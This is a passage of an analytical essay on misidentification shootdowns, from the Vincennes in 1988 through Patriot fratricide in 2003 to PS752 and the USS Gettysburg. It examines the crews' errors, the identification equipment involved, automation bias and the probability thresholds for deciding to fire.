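His testimony fits this explanation well. He remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet until it was 11 miles away, then at 10,000 feet at 10 miles, and he reported that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile. If he had called out the distance in miles and his listeners had taken the numbers as thousands of feet, "eleven, ten, nine" would have sounded like exactly this descent.

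Another problem with his account is his testimony that he had reported falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The aircraft was about 11.5 miles away when Rogers turned the firing key, so if those distances are right, the reports came too late to affect his decision. But Fogarty and Crowe concluded that the first report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and Rogers remembered the descent as one of his reasons for firing.

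Rogers preferred another explanation, involving the number that identified the track. On the data link between the ships, the airliner had two numbers:

- At 10:17 the Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474.
- A minute later another frigate, the USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's computer recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474.
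- At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used the number 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman.
- At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The display would have given him that aircraft's speed, 448 knots.

Cox states as fact that Rogers asked about track 4474 and was correctly told it was descending at 450 knots. That aircraft was an American jet on its way to land on a carrier. The investigators' timeline contains no such exchange. Fogarty found that the link had never given two aircraft the same number at the same time. That rules out one technical fault, but a person could still have asked about the old number.

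Dotterway statistically compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and concluded that they supported Rogers. A later article, *The Vicennes incident*, more cautiously treats a mix-up of the track numbers as one possible explanation.

The best evidence that the crew confused the airliner's data with the other aircraft's is the speed they remembered. Crew members recalled 445 to 450 knots, which is close to the other aircraft's speed and much faster than the airliner's. But the ship's report lists 445 knots with an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed that altitude early in its climb and again as it fell, but was not at that altitude just before the launch. The recollections may therefore combine data from different moments as well as different aircraft.

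The timing also counts against the track number as the source of the final reports. The computer dropped track 4474 at 10:23:39 at the latest, forty seconds after the operator had selected it. Fogarty dated the first wrong altitude reports to about 10:23:45. A brief look at the wrong track could explain why some of the crew remembered a descent at 20 miles, but confusion between range and altitude better explains the reports in the last twenty seconds.

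### The evidence for an attack

Rogers gave several other reasons for firing. By Bayes' rule, each is evidence of an attack only if it was more likely with an attacking fighter than with an airliner.

| Rogers's reason | Its value as evidence |
|---|---|
| The aircraft did not answer on the military distress channel | None. The task force had told its ships that airliners would not answer there |
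| It did not answer on the civil distress channel | Little. The pilots were busy with the climb and air traffic control, and the warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft they were for |
| It was heading straight for the ship | Little. The Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the centre of the air route |
| It was three to four miles off the centre line | Little. The corridor extended ten miles on either side |
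| It sent out no radar signals | Little. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the ship was unlikely to detect the airliner's weather radar |
| It was sending a military code | Strong, if the code had come from this aircraft |
| It was descending and speeding up | Strong, if true |

The first five reasons added little even together, and the last two were based on errors. The screen made one of the weaker inferences more likely by showing the corridor as a single line, so an aircraft inside the corridor appeared to be off course.

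The pilots might not have obeyed a warning even if they had heard it. On 8 June, a British Airways crew had followed an American warship's instruction to turn away and immediately had a near miss with another airliner.

Some evidence suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. It was climbing inside a civil corridor and sending a civil code. It also did not react when the ship aimed its fire-control radar at it. An F-14 might have reacted because it had radar warning equipment, whereas an airliner could not detect the signal. None of this was conclusive, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed civil routes and sent civil codes. But the climb was hard to reconcile with the diving attack the crew reported.

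### Stress and scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's accounts differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their analysis, he concluded that stress, task fixation (concentrating on one job at the expense of others) and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role".

The control room was stressful. One of the ship's two main guns jammed at 10:20. The ship then turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other at the boats, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor. Rogers kept his attention and his display on the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who ran the team that tracked aircraft, repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons in the firing sequence. A second operator pressed his own button more than twenty times while waiting for the coordinator's authorisation.

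Fogarty described the petty officer's behaviour as scenario fulfilment, which means reading ambiguous or contrary data as confirmation of an event one already expects. After the report of a military code, the petty officer was convinced he was tracking an F-14, and he then unconsciously distorted the information to fit an attack. By Crist's account, he used every gap on the voice circuit to warn the officers and was shouting by the end.

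The diagnosis explains why the error persisted better than it explains how it began. A man who expected a dive could easily accept a falling altitude figure that he would otherwise have questioned, but that does not show where the figure came from. The doctors had also arrived after the hearings closed, and Crowe admitted that the investigators had never satisfactorily explained the reports of a descent.

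Dotterway thought investigators had overemphasised stress. She believed the crew's main failure was not distinguishing between two aircraft, because they lacked negative feedback, meaning checks that correct a mistake before it spreads. The way Rogers had organised his team supports her emphasis on missing checks, although it remains unproven that the crew confused two aircraft.

Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, to a seat beside him. Lustig was supposed to assess the air threat, but he also had to keep the task force commander informed by radio. An inexperienced officer took over as anti-air warfare coordinator. Fogarty believed that the petty officer had taken the lead because he thought the new coordinator was weak. Too many people had joined the voice circuit, which made it hard to hear.

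Lustig passed the reports that the aircraft was descending on to Rogers without looking at his own console, which would have shown that it was climbing. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three others also believed the aircraft was descending, but their agreement was weak evidence because they had all heard the same reports.

An officer who had seen the aircraft slowly climbing suggested that it was commercial. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard, but nobody followed up the warning.

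This was almost the reverse of automation bias. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. Time reported suspicions in Washington that the Navy was blaming its sailors to protect Aegis, an expensive system that critics said the Navy had not tested properly. The Aegis data seem sound, because witnesses on the Sides also saw the aircraft climb and read a similar civil code. But accurate data are of limited use if the display makes a climb hard to notice, and Crowe recommended redesigning the display.

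### What the crew of the Sides saw

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the airliner on its own radar. In Cox's account, the captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, noted the aircraft's gradual climb and the lack of radar signals from it, and judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes crew could see the situation more clearly with their better radar, so he did not tell them.

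Carlson's testimony in 1988 was less clear. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, he recalled judging that the aircraft was not a threat for four reasons: it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, it was not emitting radar signals, and earlier flights had been harmless. The second reason suggests that he still thought it might be an F-14. He then turned his attention to the patrol plane. He may have decided later that the first aircraft was an airliner, or the investigators' summary may leave out part of his reasoning.

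Two other crew members aboard the Sides remembered identifying the airliner as a regular civil flight and said they had told the tactical action officer, who did not recall this. A third remembered people shouting about a commercial aircraft around the time of the launch.

An early Los Angeles Times report, *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*, named the Montgomery as a second ship whose radar had shown the airliner level or climbing. Fogarty found that the Montgomery had never detected the airliner on radar.

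The crew of the Sides read the situation correctly at the time with less capable equipment than the Vincennes had. But they had an easier task, since they were not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not coming towards them. Carlson's reasoning about the F-14 would also have been useful on the Vincennes, because there was no record of an F-14 bombing a ship.

If Carlson had reported the climb, Rogers would have had independent confirmation from another radar. Rogers might still have ignored it, as he ignored his own officer's suggestion, but a message from another captain would have carried more weight. By leading Carlson to stay silent, the better equipment on the Vincennes made a correction less likely.

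### Judgments of the captain

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. Crist and Crowe agreed. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had started the gun battle and let an airliner fly into it.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Rogers's behaviour supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held back because he had detected no radar signals from it, so he was still uncertain shortly before the reports began.

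Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci sided with Crowe and said that the crew's errors, even taken together, were not decisive. He dropped a letter of censure that Fogarty had recommended for Lustig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Carlucci argued that amid so much publicity even a mild letter would be a punishment.

Whether Rogers's decision can be defended depends on how certain a captain should be before he fires. If all lives count equally and an attack would have killed 37 people, as the one on the Stark did, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 290/(290 + 37), or 89 per cent. If the attack would have killed 300 people, the threshold is 49 per cent. Rogers could not have known that 290 people were on the aircraft, and his orders did not require him to weigh lives in this way. Under those orders, his first duty was to defend his ship, and captains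 were not to "absorb a first attack".

Rogers had little time left. His defensive missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and Iran's Maverick missiles had a maximum range of 13 miles. But a pilot had to keep the target in sight to use a Maverick, and visibility was estimated at eight to ten miles. Rogers could perhaps have waited a little longer, at some risk, while someone checked the altitude, which Lustig could have read from his display in a few seconds.

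Cox reports that other Navy officers, including captains nearby, thought Rogers's aggressiveness had put his ship in danger in the first place. Before the battle, he had moved the Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station, and a superior had ordered him back. He turned round when the helicopter came under fire and chased the boats into Iranian waters. Cox thinks the Iranians had probably fired a warning burst, and he notes that the boats were not attacking merchant ships at the time.

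The Navy's rules allowed pursuit into Iranian waters if the attackers remained an imminent threat. Fogarty accepted that boats had turned towards the ships and found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. But the admiral who gave permission to open fire did not know that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters. Crowe told the public that the ship had been in international waters and admitted only later that this was wrong.

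This criticism is compatible with Fogarty's view that Rogers had few good options in the last minute. By pursuing the boats, Rogers had brought his ship under an air route during a gun battle, which made an airliner look more threatening and left him less time to identify it.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress in control rooms, and it later sponsored experiments on the subject. He also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

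## Patriot batteries and allied aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. The Patriot computers labelled friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews accepted the labels. By contrast, the crew of the Vincennes in 1988 misread data about the airliner that their computer had recorded correctly.

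Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch radar screens. The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US secretary of defense, studied how the batteries performed in Iraq. The batteries' job was to intercept ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could still fire on an aircraft that the computer had mislabelled as a missile.

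### How an aircraft came to look like a missile

Patriot's computer classifies a track by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF challenge. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its base could meet them. The inquiry board thought much narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better.

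It is less obvious how a computer could mistake an aircraft for a ballistic missile, which follows a high arc and moves much faster. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol suggested that the batteries' radars may have interfered with one another. A radar works out distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If a second radar's pulse reflects off the same aircraft, the first radar may treat that reflection as its own echo. A delay of a ten-thousandth of a second would make the radar show a "ghost" about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. At certain heights and distances between radars, the ghost would seem to move like a short-range ballistic missile.

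Postol was guessing, as he acknowledged in his title, but John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, partly agrees with him. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes the false track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference. He had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

An IFF reply would have prevented the Patriot system from labelling the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, but Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF system, performed "very poorly" in Iraq. It had already failed in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports one cause from an Army briefing, that transponders in earlier tests became overloaded when too many units challenged aircraft at once. If a third of friendly aircraft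 failed to reply (an invented figure), silence would be only three times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft.

### What happens if nobody acts

Patriot has two engagement modes with opposite default actions. During the war, commanders also added a variation on the automatic mode.

| Setting | What a person has to do | Default if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Authorise the shot | The battery holds fire |
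| Automatic | Stop the shot if the classification is wrong | The battery fires |
| Automatic, with launchers on standby | Return a launcher to ready | The battery holds fire until a launcher is ready |

In both modes, the crew can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley says the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misclassify a track. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the semi-automatic mode was too slow. The Army then came to rely on the automatic mode.

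### The Tornado on 23 March

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in the British report, which uses Greenwich time). The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and fired. The Patriot missile killed both men in the Tornado.

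The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode, but it describes the crew as choosing to launch. If they did, the default action did not cause the shootdown.

Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before the engines started, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. They thought its power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the aircrew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

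All coalition aircraft used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the codes. The board listed this as one of the causes. However, loading the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The battery's isolation probably mattered more. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had a limited view of other air traffic, and the board thought a wider view would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

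Waiting would probably have helped too. The board thought the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on identifying false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within their rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes.

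### The F-16 on 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar without any reported American casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says he believed it was an enemy battery. Central Command did not say how long he had to decide. The radar lock was good evidence that somebody might fire at him, but it did not show whose radar it was.

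Government Executive reports that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the system had wrongly identified the jet as hostile. If so, nobody was at the controls to prevent a launch.

Pilots now had reason to fear their own side's missiles. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* describes pilots doing their best to avoid the Patriot batteries.

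### The F/A-18 on 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they told batteries to keep launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected what it took for a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

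*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, adds details from unnamed Army sources. The second battery's screen showed the track with a ballistic missile symbol, a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery itself, and indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The track did not resemble any false track the crew had seen before, and they had only seconds before the predicted impact.

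The agreement between batteries was weak evidence if they shared a source of error. If Postol is right, a second radar could even have created the false track it seemed to confirm. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the two soldiers in a control station had the same display, so they could not check each other independently either.

The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. According to Central Command's summary, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but this may describe the effect of the order rather than its wording. Riggs's sources support Hawley's account. The standby rule had put a person back in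 control of firing, but the director did not realise that this order would cause the system to fire.

Investigators also disagreed about what the battery had shot at. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley believes the track was false and that the interceptor, with no missile there to hit, homed in on the F/A-18 with its own seeker. Recordings might have settled the question, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

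### The crew that held fire

The second battery's crew could have opened a page of data that showed the target's speed, but the battery fired before anyone checked it. The check might have failed anyway, because a ghost of the kind Postol described would have seemed to move as fast as a missile. On the Vincennes, by contrast, checking the altitude would have exposed the error.

According to Riggs, another battery about 100 miles further south was tracking the lead F/A-18 of White's pair when its symbol changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat and took time to examine the flight data. They held fire, and the lead pilot survived. The next day, officers at the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen ballistic missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with the command centre and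 could fire on their own authority, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but if they are accurate, Patriot crews could contradict the computer when they had time or a recent reason for doubt. The earlier false tracks could have given every crew such a reason. Before the invasion, Riggs had watched a Raytheon employee burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles, but Douglas (2003) found in an Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, that units in different countries had not told each other about these problems.

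Riggs puts the number of false tracks in the hundreds. Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and did not engage another six because of where they were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. If there were 300 false tracks, about one ballistic missile track in 21 was real (15 out of 315).

Counting only the times a battery fired gives a much better record. According to figures in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), nine of the 11 American engagements were against real missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. Crews must therefore have dismissed most of the false tracks, unless the tracks disappeared before anyone had to decide. Either way, the two shootdowns alone make the crews' handling of false warnings look worse than it was.

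There were also so many chances for error that even a very rare mistake was likely to happen. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

### Crews trained to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper. In 2005 the laboratory published Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation*.

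Hawley's explanation is that automation had changed the soldiers' job, but the Army had not adapted how it prepared them. They now had to monitor the system, spot its rare mistakes and intervene. That takes a deep understanding of the system, but after 1991 the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. It drilled them in fixed procedures and judged them on how well they carried these out. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

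The Tornado case fits this explanation well. The Patriot crew had the final say, but their training gave them little reason to question the symbol. This is close to automation bias, although the crew did check once, by challenging the aircraft by IFF, and had no other good source of information readily available.

Vane's concern about boredom fits the evidence less well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were watching their screens and responded within a minute, and the battery that shot down White was on high alert. Better vigilance would not have helped soldiers who had already noticed the track and believed the label. Hawley partly answers this objection by arguing that monitors who have had little to do need time to understand a situation before they can judge it. In the F/A-18 case, the crew had only seconds.

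An Army investigator told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The paper identified the danger in advance, but Hawley says specialists are much better at predicting what kinds of errors will happen than when or how often they will happen.

### The case for the crews

The crews faced a real threat. Intelligence officers had predicted missiles with chemical warheads near Karbala, where White was flying. On 20 March a Patriot battery had intercepted a missile over Kuwait, and commanders credited it with protecting 4,000 soldiers. If a missile that got through would kill 100 people on average and a mistaken shot would kill one, then under the earlier formula firing is justified when the chance of a real missile is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A ballistic missile symbol that was right one time in 21 would pass that test. But a quick check that worked would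 have been better than firing at once, so the crews' best defence is that they had no time to check.

This argument is weaker for the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile would have hit a radar with only a few soldiers nearby, although losing the radar would have left other troops exposed. Central Command's list of the weapons Iraq had fired, reported in Arms Control Today, included no anti-radiation missiles. The Patriot crew could not have known this on the third night of the war, but they had less to lose by waiting.

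The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence, argues that the Tornado was descending much more steeply than in a normal landing and seemed to be seconds from impact. The RAF board, which had the Tornado's data recorder, found that the jet was following the published speed and height procedures.

It is less clear whether everyone followed the rules in the F/A-18 case. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, when there was already enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight. In the end, Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

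### More control, and its price

After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but made it more likely that an incoming missile would get through. In an Army timeline that Postol reproduces, Iraq's Al Samoud missile flies for only three to four minutes and takes about 40 seconds to rise above the horizon. Hawley thinks flights this short often leave too little time to ask permission. Iraq sent no more ballistic missiles for the batteries to intercept, so the restriction did no visible harm.

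The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, although it accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. Hawley also thinks crews could not handle a large salvo manually. The RAF wanted an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The Army added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught soldiers how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the test script.

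## Flight PS752 in 2020 and the USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, both crews expected an attack and had faulty equipment. In both cases, however, people elsewhere in the same air-defence network had information that could have prevented the mistake.

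### A radar out of line with north

On the night of the Tehran shootdown, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American soldiers in Iraq after a US drone strike killed the Iranian commander Qassem Suleimani. Iranian troops were bracing for a counter-strike, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. Airliners were still taking off from Tehran's international airport. Iran's Air Defense Coordination Center had cleared PS752 to leave, according to AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020).

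The crew that fired belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and operated a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle. They had recently moved the vehicle and, according to the defence publisher Janes, had not realigned the system with north. Every compass bearing on the operator's screen was therefore 107 degrees too high.

According to the July 2020 *Factual Report* by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, the operator detected a target at 02:43:56 GMT (06:13:56 in Tehran) on a bearing of 250 degrees (west-southwest of him), flying on a course of 52 degrees (north-east). Subtracting 107 degrees from both figures gives the true bearing and course. The aircraft was south-east of him and flying north-west, away from the airport.

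The error turned the operator's whole picture by 107 degrees, so PS752 no longer seemed to come from the direction of the international airport. An aircraft from that direction is very probably an airliner. The aircraft really was approaching, within 18 degrees of a straight line towards the unit, and the rotation did not change that angle. According to AIN, the crew took it for a hostile aircraft or missile heading for Tehran.

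The published figures vary, but too little to affect the explanation. Janes points out that the Iranian investigators' map gives the false course as 56 degrees rather than 52, and Canadian investigators say the Iranian authorities reported an error of 105 degrees rather than 107.

A misaligned radar still measures distance, height and speed correctly. PS752 was climbing, whereas a cruise missile close to its target normally flies low or dives, so the operator might have noticed something was wrong by comparing two successive heights. The crew of the Vincennes would have discovered their mistake in 1988 by making the same comparison. The Iranian operator had less reason to compare heights, because his screen seemed to show an aircraft where no airliner should have been.

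### Firing without confirmation

The operator launched the first of two missiles without confirmation from the military coordination unit, which AIN describes as a breach of procedure. The default was therefore to hold fire, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and this safeguard would have worked if the missile crew had done nothing.

They had little time to ask. The airliner was shot down around five minutes after take-off, according to AIN, and the radar detected it only after it was in the air. If the operator believed he was facing a cruise missile, he probably had even less time to decide. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 12 kilometres, roughly the range of a Tor, in 48 seconds.

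Having little time to decide makes the mistake easier to understand, but it is a weak justification for firing. If all lives count equally and the target was either an airliner carrying 176 people or an attacking missile, firing when a missile was the less likely possibility made sense only if the missile threatened more than 176 people. The operator did not know how many people were at risk, but he knew, or should have known, that he was stationed near a busy airport.

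Closing the airport for the night as a precaution would have been an easier way to deal with the danger, and the people who could have done it had hours rather than seconds. It would have delayed some passengers, but any aircraft near the capital would then have been much more likely to be hostile, so the missile crews could have fired with less risk of a mistake.

For several days nobody took responsibility for the crash. Iran then admitted that it had targeted the airliner after mistaking it for an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020).

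### The Iranian report and its Canadian critics

Iran's civil aviation authority blamed "human error" in its final report of March 2021. It concluded that an air-defence unit had misidentified the airliner as a hostile target (Reynolds, *Iran’s final report on Flight 752 blames shootdown on ‘human error’*, 2021). The Canadian government rejected the report.

A Canadian forensic team accepted that the unit was misaligned but objected that Iran had looked only at the operator's decisions. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team argued that the unit's immediate commanders should have noticed such a large error. Under standard practice, a missile unit shares information with the rest of the air-defence network. The Canadians concluded that properly functioning command and control would have prevented the shootdown.

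According to *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the Canadian criticism, Iran acknowledged that its military coordination centre had civil radar data and flight information for PS752. The centre was supposed to pass information on civil flights down through the air-defence hierarchy, but Iran never explained where the missile unit or its commanders stood in it, so nobody outside Iran could tell where the information stopped. Similarly, in 1995 the Russian government had probably received Norway's letter about the research rocket, but the radar crews had not.

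The Iranian investigators could reply that the international rules for accident investigations, known as Annex 13, are not meant to assign blame, which *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* acknowledges. This limit explains why Iran's civil aviation authority did not name a guilty commander, but a safety investigation still has to find out why nobody caught the error. The *Factual Report* had conceded that the danger from the misaligned radar could have been controlled if other planned measures had been in place.

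The Canadian conclusion is also too strong in one respect, because better information at headquarters would not have saved PS752 if the operator fired before anyone could reach him. The Canadian point about the misalignment is more convincing because it does not depend on a message arriving in the last minute. Every aircraft the unit tracked from its new position would have appeared 107 degrees away from its true bearing. A commander who compared one of those tracks with the same aircraft's track on another radar would have found the fault before PS752 took off.

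### The cruiser and its carrier

In the 2024 case, the faults affected equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft. The Gettysburg ran air defence for the Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. The group was fighting the Houthis, Yemeni rebels who had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Crews have only seconds to decide whether to fire at a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg nearly shot down a second friendly fighter jet*.

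In February 2024 a German warship had already fired by mistake at an American MQ-9 drone in the same waters. Business Insider reports that the missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg, overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, on 4 December 2025, with many of its conclusions redacted. The investigators found that the cruiser and the carrier had hardly worked together. The Gettysburg had spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. A shortage of supply ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

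The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the Truman's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen for the first time. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan the attack, and members of its control-room team did not know when the jets would leave or return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air-defence plan had not reached every unit.

### Two missiles in 92 seconds

The Houthis responded to the attack with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The strike group reassigned some of its attack jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors about it. As these jets returned to the Truman, the cruiser's crew lost track of which aircraft were still in the air.

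The clock times below come from Air Force Times and are in GMT, which is three hours behind local time. The interval between the shots and the account of the third jet come from WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025).

| Time on 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The Truman launches the planned strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft, is down |
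| 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18F. The strike group's lawyer sees friendly tracks where others had reported an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| 92 seconds after the first shot | The Gettysburg fires at another F/A-18F |
| Shortly afterwards | The crew target a third jet, but somebody on the cruiser shouts "abort" |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's watch officer gives no order to stop firing |

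The two aviators in the first jet watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone. It then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers recovered both. The crew of the other jet considered ejecting as a second missile approached, but they saw its motor burn out and waited. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

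### Why the jets looked like missiles

Each jet could identify itself automatically by answering IFF challenges and by sending its identity and position over Link 16. CAPSS, an Indian defence research centre, says everyone involved had both systems.

Neither IFF nor Link 16 worked reliably on the Gettysburg. The War Zone quotes the investigators' list of IFF faults, which included out-of-date replies on the screen and encrypted replies that did not appear at all. Link 16 had failed repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown, and the investigators also found a fault in how the ship handled the identity reports that aircraft sent over the link.

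The crew had also reduced their main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land safely, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar was malfunctioning too. When the jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens, the crew labelled them "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The crew might have coped better if they had known about the IFF fault. A new team had taken over in the control room while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that they were unaware of the fault. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

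A calculation with invented figures shows how these two beliefs combined. With four friendly jets approaching for every missile, the odds that a given track is a missile are 1 to 4. Missiles never answer an IFF challenge. If only 2 per cent of friendly jets fail to answer, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 50. If the equipment misses half of all replies, silence only doubles them. A crew who think every jet has landed might start with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a missile. The table gives the probability of a missile after the track fails to answer.

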